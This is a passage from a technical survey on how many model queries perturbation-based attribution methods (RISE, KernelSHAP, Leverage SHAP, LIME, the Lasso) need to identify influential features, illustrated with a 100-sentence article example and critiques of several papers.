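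RISE can rank the support with fewer than d queries because most of the weights in that problem are zero. Its accuracy depends on this sparsity, even though its formula doesn't use it. If all d features mattered about equally, estimating the effect of any one would require averaging over the effects of the other d − 1.

The next table applies the same calculation to the five driving sentences in articles of different lengths. It assumes σ = 1 and p = 0.5, and allows a 5% chance of any ranking error. The least-squares figures are approximate and are for an unweighted fit on the same kind of masks that RISE uses.

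| Number of sentences | Centred averages | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 540 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 740 | 1,130 |
| 10,000 | 940 | 10,170 |

Each tenfold increase in d adds about 200 queries for averaging, but multiplies the number for least squares by six the first time and by nine the second. Averaging starts to need fewer queries than least squares at somewhere between 500 and 600 sentences. This is consistent with Pihlgren and Främling's experiments, in which RISE's lead over the regressions disappeared as the number of masks rose from about one per segment to about eight.

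### Choosing mask sizes by leverage

KernelSHAP samples masks in proportion to their weights in the regression, which is a heuristic choice. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) samples them based on *leverage scores* instead. Each mask is a row in the regression, and a row's leverage measures how much the fit depends on it. Leverage is 1 for a row that contains information found nowhere else and near 0 for a row that many others could replace. Statisticians already knew that sampling rows in proportion to leverage gives a nearly optimal fit from a small sample.

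Computing leverage scores for 2^d − 2 masks in the usual way would take longer than querying every mask. Musco and Witter proved that a mask showing s features has a leverage of exactly 1/C(d, s). Since there are C(d, s) masks of that size, each size has a total leverage of 1, so all sizes should be equally likely. Their method, Leverage SHAP, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full input and on the fully hidden input.
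2. Choose a mask size at random from 1 to d − 1, with equal probabilities, and then a random mask of that size.
3. Query that mask and its opposite, which shows exactly the features the first one hides.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, avoiding duplicates.
5. Fit the constrained regression, giving each mask a weight that corrects for how likely the method was to choose it.

Musco and Witter prove that

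O(d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ))

queries are sufficient, with probability 1 − δ, for the estimated scores to make the squared error of the full regression at most 1 + ε times its minimum. This bound controls how well the scores predict the outputs of all the masks. It becomes a bound on the scores themselves through the inequality

(squared error of the scores) ≤ ε · γ · (sum of the squared Shapley values)

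where γ is the ratio of the misfit to the part of the outputs that the additive fit explains, leaving aside the part that depends only on mask size. If the additive model is exact, γ is zero and the method recovers the scores exactly once it has enough masks to determine them. Musco and Witter found that errors grew with γ in practice for all the regression-based methods they tested.

The bound is far too loose for choosing the number of queries. For 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, its two terms are about 760 and 20,000, before they are multiplied by an unspecified constant. In experiments on Communities, a dataset with about 100 features, ten queries per feature gave a median squared error of only 0.9% of the sum of the squared Shapley values.

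The experiments used eight tabular datasets and decision-tree models, for which a specialized algorithm, Tree SHAP, can compute exact Shapley values. On average over datasets and query budgets, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the KernelSHAP implementation in the widely used SHAP library. The small datasets strongly influenced this average. On California, the error was between 5% and 9% of the library's until both methods had enough queries to be exact. On the four datasets with the most features, it averaged about 65% of the library's. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of queries, Leverage SHAP would need roughly a third fewer queries on these four datasets to reach the same error.

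The SHAP library improves on basic KernelSHAP by pairing masks and avoiding duplicates. On the Communities dataset, with ten queries per feature, the median error was 8.8% for basic KernelSHAP, 1.6% for the library and 0.9% for Leverage SHAP. So the library's improvements reduced the error much more than Leverage SHAP's change in mask sizes did.

Leverage SHAP's advantage also shrank when Musco and Witter added a lot of noise to the outputs, and on a few datasets the library was then slightly better. A calculation for the additive model suggests why. With 100 features and many more queries than features, both ways of sampling give each score a variance of about 10σ²/T, because Leverage SHAP draws more informative masks but gives them less weight. Sampling masks at p = 0.5 and weighting them equally in the fit would give 4σ²/T. Some of the queries needed to estimate Shapley values are therefore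 due to the weight these values give to masks that are nearly full or nearly empty.

### Why opposite masks help

Musco and Witter found that pairing each mask with its opposite reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tested. This is surprising because the second query in a pair is redundant under the additive model, where the outputs of opposite masks always add up to y(all) + y(none). In the running example, the two opposite masks described at the start gave log-odds of 1 and −2, which add up to −1, as do the log-odds of 4 for the whole article and −5 for the empty one. Without noise, pairing therefore raises the minimum number of queries for least squares from 101 to 200.

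The benefit comes from misfit. Suppose the output contains an effect that occurs only when features A and B are both visible, represented by the product z_A·z_B. The opposite mask changes this product to (1 − z_A)(1 − z_B), and the difference between the two is

z_A·z_B − (1 − z_A)(1 − z_B) = z_A + z_B − 1.

The product is gone, and an additive model can fit the remaining sum exactly. For the two sentences that state the same fact, the differences between opposite masks fit a weight of 0.5 for each sentence, which is its correct Shapley value.

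*PolySHAP* (2026) proves a general version of this result. With paired masks, KernelSHAP gives the same Shapley value estimates as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. For 100 features, this avoids fitting 4,950 extra terms, although KernelSHAP doesn't report which features interact.

Pairing each mask with its opposite can make simple averages less accurate. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) proves that, for unbiased averaging estimators of Shapley values and related scores, pairing reduces the expected squared error if the product of the outputs for opposite masks is positive on average. This always holds for positive outputs such as probabilities. But if the additive model is exact and the outputs for the full and empty inputs add up to zero, opposite masks give outputs of equal size and opposite sign. The second query in each pair then adds no information,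 and by the paper's formula the expected squared error doubles for the same number of queries.

### Guarantees for KernelSHAP and newer estimators

KernelSHAP itself had no accuracy guarantee for a finite number of queries until Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved one. They analysed regression and averaging in the same framework, with the error ε now measured as the distance between the estimated and true lists of scores. When masks are sampled by leverage, the sufficient numbers of queries are of order

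- d × (misfit) / (δε²) + d log(d/δ) for regression
- d × (misfit + additive part) / (δε²) for averaging

where both quantities in brackets are total squared sizes over all masks, weighted as in KernelSHAP. Regression has an additional cost of about d log d queries, but after that only the misfit causes errors. Averaging avoids this initial cost, but the part of the output that the additive model could explain also adds to its error. This is the same trade-off as in the running example, where averaging needed hundreds of queries even without noise.

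The bound for KernelSHAP's own sampling is worse than the bound for leverage sampling by at most logarithmic factors, and can be better by a factor of up to d/log d, depending on which masks the misfit affects. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a compromise, the geometric mean of the two sampling probabilities. Its bound is worse than the one for leverage sampling by at most a constant factor, and can be better by a factor of √d.

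In their experiments on decision-tree models, regression was generally more accurate than averaging for the same number of queries, and the library's KernelSHAP usually came between the two. Sampling by leverage did slightly better than the compromise and clearly better than KernelSHAP's probabilities. They also constructed a model for which the compromise was much better than both leverage sampling and KernelSHAP's probabilities. So no choice of mask sizes is best for every model, and there is no way to know in advance which one suits the model at hand. The bounds can't be used to set a query budget either, because they depend on sums over all 2^d − 2 masks.

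Chen and colleagues also found that averaging worked better after they subtracted from each output an equal share of y(all) − y(none) for each visible feature. This centres the outputs while allowing for the number of visible features. An earlier variant, unbiased KernelSHAP, omits this step and tends to perform worse than the original KernelSHAP.

Li and colleagues develop the idea further by showing that the expected squared error of their averaging estimator is, apart from a constant, proportional to the average squared output. Their algorithm, Adalina, therefore makes the outputs smaller by subtracting a correction that it learns as the queries run. The correction is a function whose own Shapley values are zero, so subtracting it doesn't change the Shapley values being estimated. Adalina needs memory proportional to d, rather than d² as in several earlier methods.

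They also prove that if no output exceeds C in size, a number of queries of order

(d C²/ε²) × log(1/δ)

is enough for a total error of ε. Previous bounds for similar estimators had log(d/δ) or 1/δ in place of log(1/δ). The factor d seems to conflict with the logarithmic growth of averaging in the table above, but the two results measure different errors. Li and colleagues limit the square root of the summed squared errors over all d scores. If the permitted squared error per feature stays fixed, ε² grows in proportion to d and the factor d cancels. Ranking every feature correctly then adds a logarithm, because with more features it is more likely that at least one has an unusually large error.

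These theorems all show how many queries are enough, but none proves that a better estimator is impossible. Musco and Witter note that order d/ε observations is the best possible in the worst case when choosing which data points to observe in a general linear regression, but KernelSHAP's regression has a special structure, so that result doesn't directly apply. The minimum of d + 1 queries for unrestricted weights does apply, but only to exact recovery.

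### The default budget for the ferry article

The SHAP library's KernelSHAP runs 2d + 2,048 queries by default, which is 2,248 for the 100 sentences in the running example. If the budget allows, the library includes every mask of a given size. Here it can include all 200 masks that show or hide exactly one sentence, which leaves 2,048 queries for random masks of other sizes.

If the outputs were additive and free of noise, the 100 masks that show one sentence would be enough, because each would return −5 plus that sentence's weight. The other 2,148 queries would be redundant. With noise of σ = 1, the full budget gives each weight a standard error of about 0.07, so even sentences 68 and 90, with weights of 1, stand out. Least squares could identify all five driving sentences with about 200 queries, using masks that show half the sentences, so the default budget is about 11 times what this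 task requires. The extra queries would be more useful for reducing the errors caused by misfit.

The default allows fewer queries per feature when the input is divided more finely. It allows 22 queries per sentence for 100 sentences, but 2.8 per token if the explainer divides the article into 2,500 tokens. With 10,000 features the default is 22,048 queries, and a paired fit needs about 20,000 to have a unique solution. Only the remaining 9% average out the noise, so the variance of each score is about 11 times what it would be if the fit didn't have to separate the features. The library can also add a penalty that favours few non-zero scores, which changes this calculation.

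### What exact SHAP values can fail to reveal

More queries bring an estimate closer to the exact Shapley values, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even exact values can fail to answer the questions people ask. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. The scores from a *complete* method add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. When the output is a sum of functions of single features, a *linear* method gives each feature the score it would have received from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

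Suppose a user wants to know how the model responds to small changes in one feature, for example whether a higher income would improve a loan application. The user sees only the scores and has to choose between two possible behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

(chance of recognizing the first behaviour) + (chance of recognizing the second) ≤ 1

where each chance is the lowest over all models that behave in that way. Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

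For a model with a single feature, the SHAP value is the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. Two models with the same outputs at these two points therefore have the same SHAP value, even if one is flat near the actual input and the other rises steeply there. The proof constructs such pairs for models with any number of features.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary within some interval around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside that interval. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with a piecewise linear function outside it, as moderately sized neural networks are, and that the user has no information other than the scores.

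A sentence that is either shown or hidden has no nearby values, so the theorem doesn't establish whether hiding it affects the output. Even exact scores can miss such an effect. Suppose the output is z_A − 2z_A·z_B. Showing A raises the output by 1 if B is hidden and lowers it by 1 if B is visible. These effects cancel, so A has a Shapley value of zero even though it always affects the output. RISE with p = 0.5 would also rank A with the irrelevant features.

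Real models may not resemble the theorem's worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple polynomials and trained neural networks. For a family of polynomials with one random coefficient, they showed that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the local slope for between 25% and 50% of the polynomials. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets. For 20 inputs per dataset, they tested whether the scores showed the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as poor as guessing.

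These tests measure the effects of small changes, which SHAP values are not designed to predict. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on its assumptions. If so, a SHAP value correctly describes how to divide the difference from the baseline among the features, and the mistake is to read it as a prediction about something else. The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

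The defence does not solve the practical problem, because people do read the scores as predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model about it directly. For example, a user who wants to know whether the model would give the same answer without sentence 31 of the ferry article can hide that sentence and run the model once more.

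## Looking for only a few features: Lasso and LIME

Least squares needs at least d + 1 queries because it allows every feature to have any weight. Allowing only k non-zero weights rules out most of the explanations that fit the outputs, and can reduce the number of queries from order d to order k log d.

Suppose there are four features, A to D, and only A matters, with a weight of 2. The constant is zero and there is no noise. Three queries show A and B, then A and C, then B and D, and return 2, 2 and 0. These outputs fit any weights of the form

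A = 2 − t, B = t, C = t, D = −t

for any number t, so least squares can't choose between them. Ridge regression, which prefers a small sum of squared weights, picks t = 0.5 and spreads the weight over all four features. The true solution, t = 0, is the only one with a single non-zero weight. It is also the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. An explainer can therefore find it either by searching for the fewest non-zero weights or by minimizing the sum of absolute weights.

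### Trying every support

Exhaustive search, which tries every candidate support, needs the fewest queries of the methods compared here, but it has to fit C(d, k) regressions.

Trying every candidate set is still feasible for small problems. A computer that fits a million small regressions per second would get through the 75 million candidates in the running example in 75 seconds. Finding ten sentences out of 100 would take it about 200 days, and finding five out of 10,000 would take about 26,000 years. The search also requires a value for k, because adding features to a set never worsens its fit to the outputs.

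### How the Lasso finds a short list

The Lasso replaces the search with a single optimization that standard software solves quickly. It first centres and scales each mask entry:

x = (z − p) / √(p(1 − p))

With p = 0.5, x is +1 for a visible feature and −1 for a hidden one, and every weight is half its original size. The Lasso then chooses the constant and the weights that minimize

(1/2T) × sum over queries of [y − w₀ − (w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)]² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

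where λ is a penalty that the user sets.

The penalty grows by λ for each unit of weight. Giving a feature a small weight reduces the first term at a rate equal to the average product of the feature's column and the residuals, the parts of the outputs that the fit leaves unexplained. If that rate is below λ, the weight would add more to the penalty than it takes off the first term, so it stays at exactly zero. The penalty also shrinks the remaining features' weights, by roughly λ each when the columns are nearly uncorrelated. Refitting those features by least squares removes the shrinkage.

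Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gives conditions under which the Lasso finds exactly the right features, with the right signs:

- The columns of the relevant features must not be close to linearly dependent, or the fit can't separate their effects.
- If a regression predicts the column of an irrelevant feature from the columns of the relevant ones, the absolute values of its coefficients must add up to less than 1, by some fixed margin. This is the *incoherence* condition.
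- The penalty must be large compared with σ√(ln(d − k)/T), so that noise doesn't bring in irrelevant features, and small compared with the smallest non-zero weight.

The incoherence condition is the least obvious. Suppose that an irrelevant feature's column equals 0.6 times the sum of two relevant columns. One unit of weight on the irrelevant feature then has the same effect on the prediction as 0.6 units on each relevant one, but adds 1 unit to the penalty instead of 1.2. If both relevant weights are positive, the Lasso therefore includes the wrong feature however many queries the explainer runs. Smooth masks, such as those RISE uses, can come close to this. A pixel midway between two relevant pixels has a mask value near their average, so the coefficients that approximate its column from theirs add up to nearly 1.

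### Wainwright's threshold

For measurements whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers, Wainwright proves a sharp threshold at

T = 2k ln(d − k) + k + 1

As the problem grows, the chance of exact recovery tends to one above this number, if the penalty meets the conditions already given, and to zero below it, whatever the penalty. In his simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features, the success rate rose quickly around the predicted number, and more sharply in the larger problems.

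For k = 5, the main term 2k ln(d − k) is about 46 queries when d = 100 and 92 when d = 10,000. The remaining terms raise these to 52 and 98, so a hundredfold increase in the number of features less than doubles the number of queries.

To derive the formula, suppose the Lasso has found the right k features. The penalty makes their weights too small, so part of their effect remains in the residuals. An irrelevant feature gets zero weight if the average product of its column and the residuals is at most λ in absolute value. Without noise, this average is a random number with a standard deviation of about λ√(k/(T − k − 1)). The largest of these averages across the d − k irrelevant features is about √(2 ln(d − k)) standard deviations from zero. Setting that distance equal to λ and solving for T gives the threshold.

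Noise adds to the residuals and raises the requirement to approximately

T = 2(k + σ²/λ²) ln(d − k)

plus smaller terms. A larger λ would reduce the effect of noise, but λ has to stay below the smallest weight. In the running example that weight is 0.5 after scaling, so when σ = 1, σ²/λ² is more than 4 and usually well above it. The figures of 46 and 92 therefore apply only when noise is weak.

The next table extends this calculation to a 95% chance of finding exactly the five driving sentences, with σ = 1, p = 0.5 and the best λ, which is about 0.3. The exhaustive search column adds up the chances that an irrelevant sentence replaces one of the two weakest driving sentences. Both columns use normal approximations. The last two columns repeat the earlier figures for ranking all five sentences first.

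| Number of sentences | Exhaustive search | Lasso | Centred averages | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 210 | 540 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 260 | 740 | 1,130 |
| 10,000 | 190 | 320 | 940 | 10,170 |

With 100 sentences, the Lasso needs about as many queries as least squares, so assuming sparsity saves nothing at this noise level. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Lasso, which has to determine how many sentences matter, while each of the other methods only has to rank them or is given k = 5. With 10,000 sentences, the Lasso needs about 3% as many queries as least squares and a third as many as averaging.

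The saving also disappears when too many features matter. With ten relevant features out of 100, Wainwright's threshold is 101 queries, which is also the minimum for least squares. If 5% of the features matter, as might happen when an explainer divides an image into smaller and smaller pieces, the threshold exceeds the number of features once there are more than about 14,000. Wainwright showed in 2007 that exhaustive search would still need only a number of queries proportional to d in this case, provided the smallest weight doesn't shrink too fast. He left open whether any efficient method could do the same.

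### From Gaussian measurements to masks

Masks contain zeros and ones, so Wainwright's theorem doesn't cover them. The closest result is in *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (Omidiran and Wainwright, 2008), which studies measurements whose entries are each zero with probability 1 − γ and Gaussian otherwise. For any fixed γ, Omidiran and Wainwright prove that the Lasso succeeds above the same threshold of 2k ln(d − k) measurements, although the smallest weight must meet a somewhat stricter condition. Their explanation is that in large problems, the difficulty comes mainly from the number of irrelevant features and less from the strength of the signal.

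A centred mask entry at p = 0.5 also has a mean of zero and a fixed size. The argument for the threshold uses little more than the variance of the entries and the fact that sums of many of them are nearly Gaussian, so it is reasonable to expect a similar threshold for centred coin-toss masks, but neither paper proves it. The keep probability p drops out of the formula when noise is weak, but it matters when noise is strong because scaling multiplies each weight by √(p(1 − p)), so λ must be smaller when p is far from 0.5.

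Omidiran and Wainwright also prove that no method can recover the support and its signs with a probability that tends to one if γT times the square of the smallest weight stays bounded as the problem grows. For masks, this means that each relevant feature has to switch between visible and hidden often enough to stand out from the noise.

Centring matters more for the Lasso than for most methods. Uncentred columns all contain zeros and ones and so resemble each other, even when the explainer tosses a separate coin for each feature. If the fit has no constant, the coefficients in the incoherence condition add up to

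kp / (1 − p + kp)

which is 0.83 for k = 5 and p = 0.5, and 0.98 for p = 0.9. After centring, the sum tends to zero as the number of queries grows. Including an unpenalized constant in the fit has the same effect as subtracting the average of each column and of the outputs.

### Three recovery methods on the same queries

Karakaya and Ercetin compared exhaustive search, the Lasso and least squares on simulated data. The data had 12 features, two of which had random Gaussian weights, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They drew each mask by independent random choices and gave all three methods the same masks and outputs. For the Lasso and least squares, they took the two features with the largest absolute weights as the answer. They repeated this for a range of query budgets and counted how often each method identified the correct two features.

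Exhaustive search went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within a narrow range of query budgets, close to Karakaya and Ercetin's information benchmark. The Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. They call the difference between exhaustive search and the Lasso an *algorithmic gap*, a range of budgets in which the outputs contain enough information to find the features but the Lasso still often fails.

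The order of the three methods is what theory predicts, but the experiment is too small to show how the gaps grow. For d = 12 and k = 2, Wainwright's threshold is 12 queries, the same as the number of features, so there is little room for the Lasso to show a logarithmic saving. (The threshold is for large problems and requires every irrelevant weight to be exactly zero, so taking the two largest weights can succeed with fewer.)

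The random weights also make the methods harder to compare. In about 15% of trials, at least one of the two weights is smaller than the noise, and all three methods will often miss it until there are many queries. All three are also given the fact that exactly two features matter. Finally, the additive model generated the data, so the experiment doesn't test which method works best when a real model isn't exactly additive.

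Karakaya and Ercetin also ran an experiment that includes misfit. They used fewer queries than features, gave each relevant feature a weight of +1 or −1, and compared the Lasso with ridge regression. With an additive model and random noise, both methods' error rates fell from almost 100% to almost zero as the noise decreased, and the Lasso reached a low error rate at a higher noise level than ridge regression. They then replaced the noise with a fixed effect that depended on pairs of features. The Lasso still did better when this effect was small, but when it was larger, neither method's error rate fell to zero.

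They take this as evidence that the outputs contain too little information. But the outputs had no noise, and the pairwise effect was a fixed function of the mask, so an explainer that knew the function could subtract it and recover the additive part. The failure therefore comes from the additive fit and doesn't show a limit on what can be learned from the queries.

### What LIME actually fits

Karakaya and Ercetin use the Lasso to represent LIME, which is only partly accurate. LIME, as proposed in 2016, used the Lasso to select a fixed number of features and then fitted their weights by least squares. The public software instead fits the weights by ridge regression, after an optional feature-selection step.

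Damien Garreau and his co-authors analysed LIME's three versions, leaving out the selection step. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) covers tables of numbers, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) covers text, and a paper by Garreau and Mardaoui covers images. The versions also differ in ways other than the kind of input.

| | Images | Text | Tables |
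|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | A segment | A distinct word, with all its occurrences | Whether a number stays in its original quarter of the training data |
| How LIME hides it | Fills the segment with its average colour | Deletes the word | Draws a number from another quarter |
| How LIME draws masks | Shows each segment with probability 1/2 | Picks how many words to delete, from 1 to d with equal probability, then picks the words | Keeps each number in its quarter with probability 1/4 |
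| Default number of queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

LIME then fits a ridge regression to the weighted masks. The default penalty of 1 has little effect at ordinary widths. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, with the default settings, the fit for tabular data was indistinguishable from ordinary least squares. In their example with 5,000 queries, a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank the coefficients.

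Ridge regression doesn't set coefficients to exactly zero, so LIME without feature selection gives every feature a score. The user sees a short list because LIME displays only the largest scores, such as the top five positive ones for images. Unlike the Lasso's penalty, this truncation doesn't change how many queries the fit needs.

LIME's default budgets are also large enough to make sparsity unnecessary. An image typically has about 100 segments, so 1,000 queries allow ten per segment. The documents in Garreau and Mardaoui's study of text have a few dozen distinct words, so 5,000 queries allow more than 50 per word. With this many queries per feature, least squares works whether or not only a few features matter. The logarithmic minimum that Karakaya and Ercetin apply to LIME describes what a sparse method might achieve, not what LIME does with its default settings.

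Replacing the ridge fit with a Lasso wouldn't automatically deliver that saving for text. The Lasso works much better when independent coin tosses decide which words to delete. LIME instead varies the number of deleted words so widely that the columns for any two words have a correlation of about 1/3, because both words are likely to be visible when it deletes few. Even after centring, the coefficients in the incoherence condition add up to k/(k + 2) for k relevant words, or 0.71 for five. Repeating the argument behind Wainwright's threshold for these masks, with five positive weights, 100 words and no distance weighting, gives about 190 queries instead of 52.

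### How LIME's guarantees grow with d

Each of the three studies proves that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of queries grows, and gives a number of queries that is enough for the distance from those values to be at most ε. If the model's output never exceeds 1 in size, the permitted chance of failure is η and ν is the width of LIME's neighbourhood, these numbers are of order

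- d⁷ e^(4/ν²) log(8d/η) / ε² for images
- d⁹ e^(10/ν²) log(8d/η) / ε² for text
- d⁷ b⁸ e^(2/ν²) log(8d/η) / (c^(4d) ε²) for tables

where b is the number of ranges into which LIME divides each numerical feature, 4 by default, and

c = 1/b + (1 − 1/b) e^(−1/(2ν²)).

Because of the factor c^(4d), the width determines how fast the bound for tables grows with the number of features d. With a fixed width of 1, c is about 0.70, so each additional feature multiplies the bound by about four, on top of the growth in d⁷. LIME's default width for tables, √(0.75d), increases with d, which keeps the exponential factor below about 7.4. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula is exponential in d if the width stays fixed, although they describe the requirement at small widths as polynomial in d.

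These numbers are all too large to use as query budgets. For a table with only ten features, the default width, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the full bound, including constants, is about 10²⁰ queries. For text, the factor e^(10/ν²) alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹ at the default width ν = 0.25.

The high powers of d come from the methods of proof and don't show how many queries LIME needs. In an additive model with constant noise and equally weighted random masks, the variance of each least-squares weight is about σ²/(p(1 − p)(T − d)), so keeping the total squared error below a fixed limit takes a number of queries roughly proportional to d. Garreau and Mardaoui attribute the difference between d⁷ for images and d⁹ for text to their proof technique, and don't recommend using fewer samples for images.

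The formula for the coefficients' limits is more useful. When the width is large, an image segment's coefficient approaches the same difference in average output that determines its rank in RISE. For tabular data, a feature that the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero in the limit, and a linear model's features get coefficients proportional to their true weights. With enough queries, LIME can therefore find the features that a simple model uses, even though its fit doesn't assume sparsity.

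For other models, the limit depends on the width, so more queries make the answer more stable but don't show which answer is right. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

### Sparse recovery with language models

ContextCite uses the Lasso to fit its additive model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the Lasso fit predicted the outputs well with few queries, while ordinary least squares did not.

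ContextCite's Antarctica example, in which two of 98 sentences mainly produced the answer, fits the theory. Wainwright's threshold for d = 98 and k = 2 is about 21 queries, and ContextCite used 32. Finding five relevant sentences out of 100 would take 52 queries even with weak noise, so 32 would be too few. The Lasso would probably still find the strongest sentences with 32, because a larger penalty can exclude the irrelevant ones, though it would also exclude the weakest relevant ones.

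A small query budget doesn't always mean that a method uses sparse recovery. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) explains the answers of a closed language model by running a smaller open model on the masked inputs, so the closed model runs only once, to generate the answer. This saves money, but the scores then describe which inputs make the answer likely according to the smaller model. It fits the scores with weighted least squares and no sparsity penalty.

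In the best configurations of Picov and Goru's sampling strategy, Sparse-K, the number of queries grows as M log M for all but the shortest inputs, where M is the number of features, although they describe the strategy as logarithmic in M. Sparse-K uses c log K queries, where c and K are settings that depend on M. In those configurations, c equals M and K is proportional to √M. The number of queries therefore grows faster than it does when hiding one sentence at a time. For 13 sentences and K = 4√M, Sparse-K uses about 35 queries with natural logarithms, compared with 13 for hiding each sentence once.

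The test questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which annotators marked the sentences that support each answer. The F1 score combines the share of selected sentences that were marked with the share of marked sentences that the method selected.

| Number of sentences | Examples | F1, Sparse-K | F1, hiding one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
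| 9–11 | 99 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Sparse-K did better in every group, but the table shows the best of several configurations for each group, which Picov and Goru chose using the same examples. This matters most in the last group, where the second-best configuration scored 0.48 and the third-best 0.40. Another limitation is that the annotators marked the sentences that support the answer, which may differ from the ones that influenced the model. The results suggest that hiding several sentences at once can be more informative than hiding one at a time. They don't test whether the query budget can grow logarithmically with the number of sentences, because the examples have so few sentences and most groups used more queries than sentences.

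### Compressed sensing inside DNA models

Biologists use a similar procedure, *in silico saturation mutagenesis*, to find which letters in a DNA sequence influence a model's prediction. They change each letter in turn to each of the three others and run the model on every altered sequence. A sequence of 1,000 letters therefore requires 3,000 runs, plus one for the original.

*Accelerating in silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing* (Schreiber, Nair and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to a constant number of runs, regardless of sequence length. Its method, Yuzu, applies to models with convolutional layers, in which each output depends only on a short stretch of the input. Changing one letter therefore alters only a few nearby outputs of a layer, and the rest differ from the original sequence's outputs by zero. Yuzu combines the differences from many altered sequences into a small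 number of mixtures, applies the convolution to them, and then separates the results.

Yuzu made the whole procedure more than ten times as fast on several common model designs. It cut the time spent on convolutions by several orders of magnitude, and the advantage grew with sequence length.

Yuzu's constant number of runs is consistent with the lower bounds, which grow with the number of features, because those bounds apply to explainers that use only the final output for each masked input. Yuzu uses the values inside the network, and each run yields many of them. It also uses the design of the layer to determine where the non-zero differences can be. Schreiber and colleagues therefore don't need to assume that only a few letters matter to the prediction, and their results don't show that only a few do.

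### How sparse the measured effects are

ContextCite provides more direct evidence. It counts a sentence as relevant if removing that sentence alone changes the probability of the model's output by at least a factor of two. In both news summaries and question answering, few sentences met this threshold, even when the context was long. Like any method that removes one sentence at a time, the test can miss sentences that duplicate each other, and it ignores effects below the threshold.

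Small effects can matter when there are many of them. Suppose each of the 95 irrelevant sentences in the running example had a weight of 0.3 or −0.3. Removing any one of them would change the odds of the answer by a factor of only about 1.35, so none would pass the test. But with p = 0.5, together they would add 95 × 0.3²/4 = 2.1 to the variance of each output. This variance would act as extra noise when using Lasso to find the five strong sentences, and would more than double the 210 queries needed when σ = 1.

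We can't tell from the number of sentences the Lasso selects whether the effects are sparse, because that number depends on the penalty λ. A large enough λ leaves only one or two non-zero weights even if all 100 sentences matter.

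## When features act together

An additive model gives each feature the same effect whether or not the others are visible. This is wrong when features act together, and extra queries don't correct it. The explainer then needs a larger model, which has many more possible terms and so takes more queries, more computing time or both.

### What more queries can't fix

In the experiment mentioned earlier in which Karakaya and Ercetin replaced noise with pairwise effects, the output for a mask z was

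y = (φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d) + α × (sum over all i and j of Q_ij zᵢzⱼ)

where k of the weights φ were +1 or −1 and the rest were zero. Q is a fixed, symmetric table of numbers, and α sets the strength of the pairwise effects. They scaled Q so that the two parts were equally strong on average at α = 1. They report that the error rates of both the Lasso and ridge regression levelled off above zero even where the additive part was the stronger of the two.

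The pairwise part causes errors partly by shifting the best-fitting weights. With masks drawn at p = 0.5, the best additive weight for feature i is

φᵢ + α × (sum of row i of Q)

so a feature with φᵢ = 0 can end up with a larger weight than one with φᵢ = 1. More queries only estimate that misleading weight more precisely. It is debatable whether choosing such a feature is a mistake, because hiding it does change the output. By the definition of support used here it belongs to the support, but the experiment counts it as wrong. Karakaya and Ercetin also give no values for d, k or T, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from having fewer queries than features.

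In any additive fit to T queries, the random variation in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but more queries do not reduce the error from ignoring how features act together.

### The Fourier expansion

Suppose sentences A and B add 4 to the log-odds when both are visible and nothing otherwise, while sentence C adds 2 by itself. If the constant term is zero, the output is 4·z_A·z_B + 2·z_C.

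| A | B | C | Output | Best additive model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | shown | shown | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| shown | shown | hidden | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| shown | hidden | shown | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| shown | hidden | hidden | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| hidden | shown | shown | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| hidden | shown | hidden | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| hidden | hidden | shown | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0 | −1 | +1 |

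The additive model gives all three sentences a weight of 2, so it doesn't show that A and B depend on each other and C doesn't. The differences follow a simple pattern. If x is +1 for a visible feature and −1 for a hidden one, each difference equals x_A·x_B, and the output is exactly

y = 2 + x_A + x_B + x_C + x_A·x_B.

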